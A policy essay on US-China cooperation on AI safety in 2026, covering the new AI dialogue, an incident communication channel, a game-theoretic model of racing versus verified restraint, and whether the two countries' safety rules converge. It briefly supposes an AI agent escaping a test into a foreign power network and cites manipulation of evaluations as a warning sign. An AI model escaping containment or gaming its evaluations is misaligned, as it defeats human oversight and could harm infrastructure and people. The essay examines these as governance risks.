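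Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with how Chinese companies do business. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes China's strategy as winning users worldwide with cheap, open models, and reports that Bessent wants more American open models to compete with them. Terrorists can download an open model as easily as anyone else. To keep the most capable models from them, both governments would have to limit what their developers publish, and each would give up a way to gain influence abroad.

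China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue, scheduled another exchange for November and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

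On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could presumably learn about American advances and vulnerabilities in the same way, which may make both sides guarded.

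Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement's scope is unclear from Bessent's remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a small drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in other countries.

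By early December the dialogue existed and the leaders had agreed on a channel, but neither government appeared to have published any results from the November exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel could be the most useful result so far. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and could reasonably suspect an intelligence agency. A prompt message from Washington explaining the accident and how to stop the agent might prevent retaliation.

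A message saying that an AI incident was an accident would help only if Chinese officials believed it, and a government that had ordered a real attack could make the same claim. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel, limited to technical information, that officials would use routinely between emergencies. Routine use would give each side a record to judge an urgent message against. Under the proposal, officials would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state, though in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident was a hostile act.

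A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with a role in frontier AI, from CAISI to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or talks with rivals. It describes a similar problem in China. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, adds that China has not yet said publicly what it wants from the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda.

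### Why each rival may refuse restraint

Each country loses little by exchanging test methods. Agreeing to slow down is much harder, as a simple example with invented values shows. Suppose each country can either race ahead with a dangerous line of research or hold back until safeguards catch up.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
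| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

*Hypothetical values.*

Both countries prefer holding back together (a payoff of 3 each) to racing together (1 each). But if China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Allies who choose a common test don't have this problem, because neither gains by abandoning a test the other uses.

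Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose the two countries sign a pact to hold back, and each has a 50% chance of catching the other if it cheats. Once a country catches the other cheating, it starts racing too, and both get 1. A country that cheats on a compliant rival then gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying.

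A country still has to worry that its rival will cheat. With a 50% chance of detection, the United States gains 0.5 by complying if China also complies (3 instead of 2.5). If China cheats, the United States loses 0.5 by complying (an average of 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get by racing). So it should comply only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Average value of cheating on a compliant rival | How likely the rival must be to comply before complying pays |
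|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | Complying never pays |
| 50% | 2.5 | More than 50% |
| 80% | 1.6 | More than 12.5% |

*Calculated from the hypothetical values above.*

The better the verification, the less the countries need to trust each other. At 80%, the United States could rationally comply even if it thought China would probably cheat, because it would lose little before finding out.

Wagman (2026) argues for a pact along these lines in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The pact would instead aim to make detection likely enough, and penalties heavy enough, that complying is rational. In the example, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes one in three. If the cheating side also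 lost trade worth 2 when caught, that threshold would fall to one in five.

Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, rather than negotiate a general limit on the pace of AI development. These signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous ability arriving faster than safeguards, each country would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached that ability.

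Many of these signs are visible only inside a company. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed, could see more. But Wagman points out that evaluators alone would not assure the American or Chinese government that a laboratory in the other country had stopped. Each government would have to admit the other's inspectors or find evidence that both trusted, and would worry about espionage either way.

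Restraint is also harder when a dangerous ability is useful. Perry World House notes that many hazardous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit, have military or intelligence value. If successful cheating were worth 6 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60% before complying became the better choice, even if a government had no doubts about its rival. A pact on models that escape human control should be easier to reach than one on cyber-attacks, because neither government gains from a model it cannot control.

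### Do Chinese and Western safety rules converge?

A pact on warning signs would be easier to write if the United States and China already agreed on what is dangerous. GCSP's article argues that they increasingly do. It finds agreement on four extreme risks, on using computing power to decide which models need scrutiny, on testing before release and on reporting incidents. The Western rules only partly support this claim.

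| Claimed agreement | What Western rules provide | Chinese evidence in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Four risks: cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, loss of control | The EU's Code covers all four; California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation | A published framework on frontier risks |
| A threshold of about 10^26 training operations | 10^26 in California and New York, but 10^25 in the EU; the federal threshold is secret and depends on hacking ability | A special tier "near the same marker" in a framework from TC260, a national standards committee |
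| Testing before release | Required in the EU; California lets developers choose their approach; federal testing is voluntary | A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the research group Concordia, and TC260 standards that "point in the same direction" |
| Prompt incident reports | Usually 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from January 2027, and 2 to 15 days under the EU's Code | "Rapid reporting of serious incidents" |

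The article also makes the Western rules look stricter than they are. It says that California requires reports of stolen model weights and loss of control, but omits that this applies only if someone is hurt. It presents President Trump's June order as a step towards testing. But Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only purpose it gives for early access is to identify which models it covers.

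The Chinese evidence is harder to judge because the article quotes no Chinese requirement and doesn't explain what happens to a company that ignores one. Shanghai AI Lab can decide how to test its own models, but its framework does not bind Moonshot or Alibaba. Fritz and Giardini compared binding Chinese rules with European ones, but the Chinese rules covered matters such as content moderation and price discrimination, which have little to do with escaping agents.

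Chinese priorities seem to be changing. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia's annual report, which found that concern in China has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The papers are evidence of interest, but they don't show that developers test their models more carefully.

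The two countries therefore have similar worries but not yet similar legal duties. Their shared worries are enough to start a technical discussion about how to contain an AI agent, but not enough for mutual recognition of test results, because an American official would have no Chinese result that was both legally required and independently checked.

### Whether to start with allies, with China or with everyone

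Supporters of an allies-first approach think democracies should agree among themselves first and keep their lead over China. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and puts allied unity and a technological lead before a deal with Beijing, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Allies can also agree faster, and they risk less when they share details of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

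The drawback is that China may not want to join later. According to ABC News, China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". An article in China-US Focus reports that the American-led AI framework is widely seen in China as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Officials who see it that way will probably read a later invitation as a demand to accept rules that others wrote to contain China.

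Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reverses the order of these steps. It proposes putting AI at the top of the agenda for a summit with China, and discusses working with allies as an option if that cooperation fails. The two approaches are more compatible than they seem, because governments can restrict chips and still exchange advice on preventing accidents, much as the United States did in November 2026.

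Others want narrow cooperation with China now, without waiting for trust or a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from Brookings, explains that neither country would make its safety measures depend on a concession from the other. The two countries would regularly share how they assess and respond to a particular danger, and each would act on what it learned.

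This approach avoids the problem in the payoff table by choosing measures worth taking whatever the rival does. A laboratory that learns to better isolate its test environment protects itself even if no Chinese laboratory does the same. The approach requires little sacrifice and could begin at once, but it cannot deliver the restraint that Wagman wants, because a country will pause research only if its rival does too. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the September talks should also explore slowing development. Trump's reluctance even to add guardrails suggests that parallel measures are the most the current dialogue can achieve.

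A deal between the US and China would also leave out the other 191 UN members, some of which could be worse off. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop publishing the weights of very capable models, universities and companies in developing countries would lose models they can run without permission from either government. Supporters of universal governance can fairly argue that these countries should help decide. Their case is weaker on speed and enforcement, because the UN dialogue has no power over developers and the two leading AI countries can ignore its conclusions. The UN could more realistically review a bilateral agreement, press for fair access and help other countries use the agreement's safety methods.

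Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues are more pessimistic about all of these routes. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), they argue that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction grow too serious. For example, AI failures might freeze financial markets, or autonomous weapons might cross an agreed line. Governments in a crisis tend to use plans that already exist, so they recommend preparing draft treaties, networks of experts and diplomatic back-channels in advance.

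The events of 2026 fit this view reasonably well. The American and Chinese leaders had already agreed to a dialogue when the summer's break-ins happened, so they did not need a crisis to start talking. But the break-ins, which did limited damage, were followed only by a communication channel and some general promises. Neither country accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

Waiting for a crisis is still dangerous, because the harm could be irreversible and a disaster might divide the two countries instead of bringing them together. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing might respond by speeding up its own military AI. The preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would be most valuable in the first few hours, when officials would need to know whom to call and what evidence the other side would accept.
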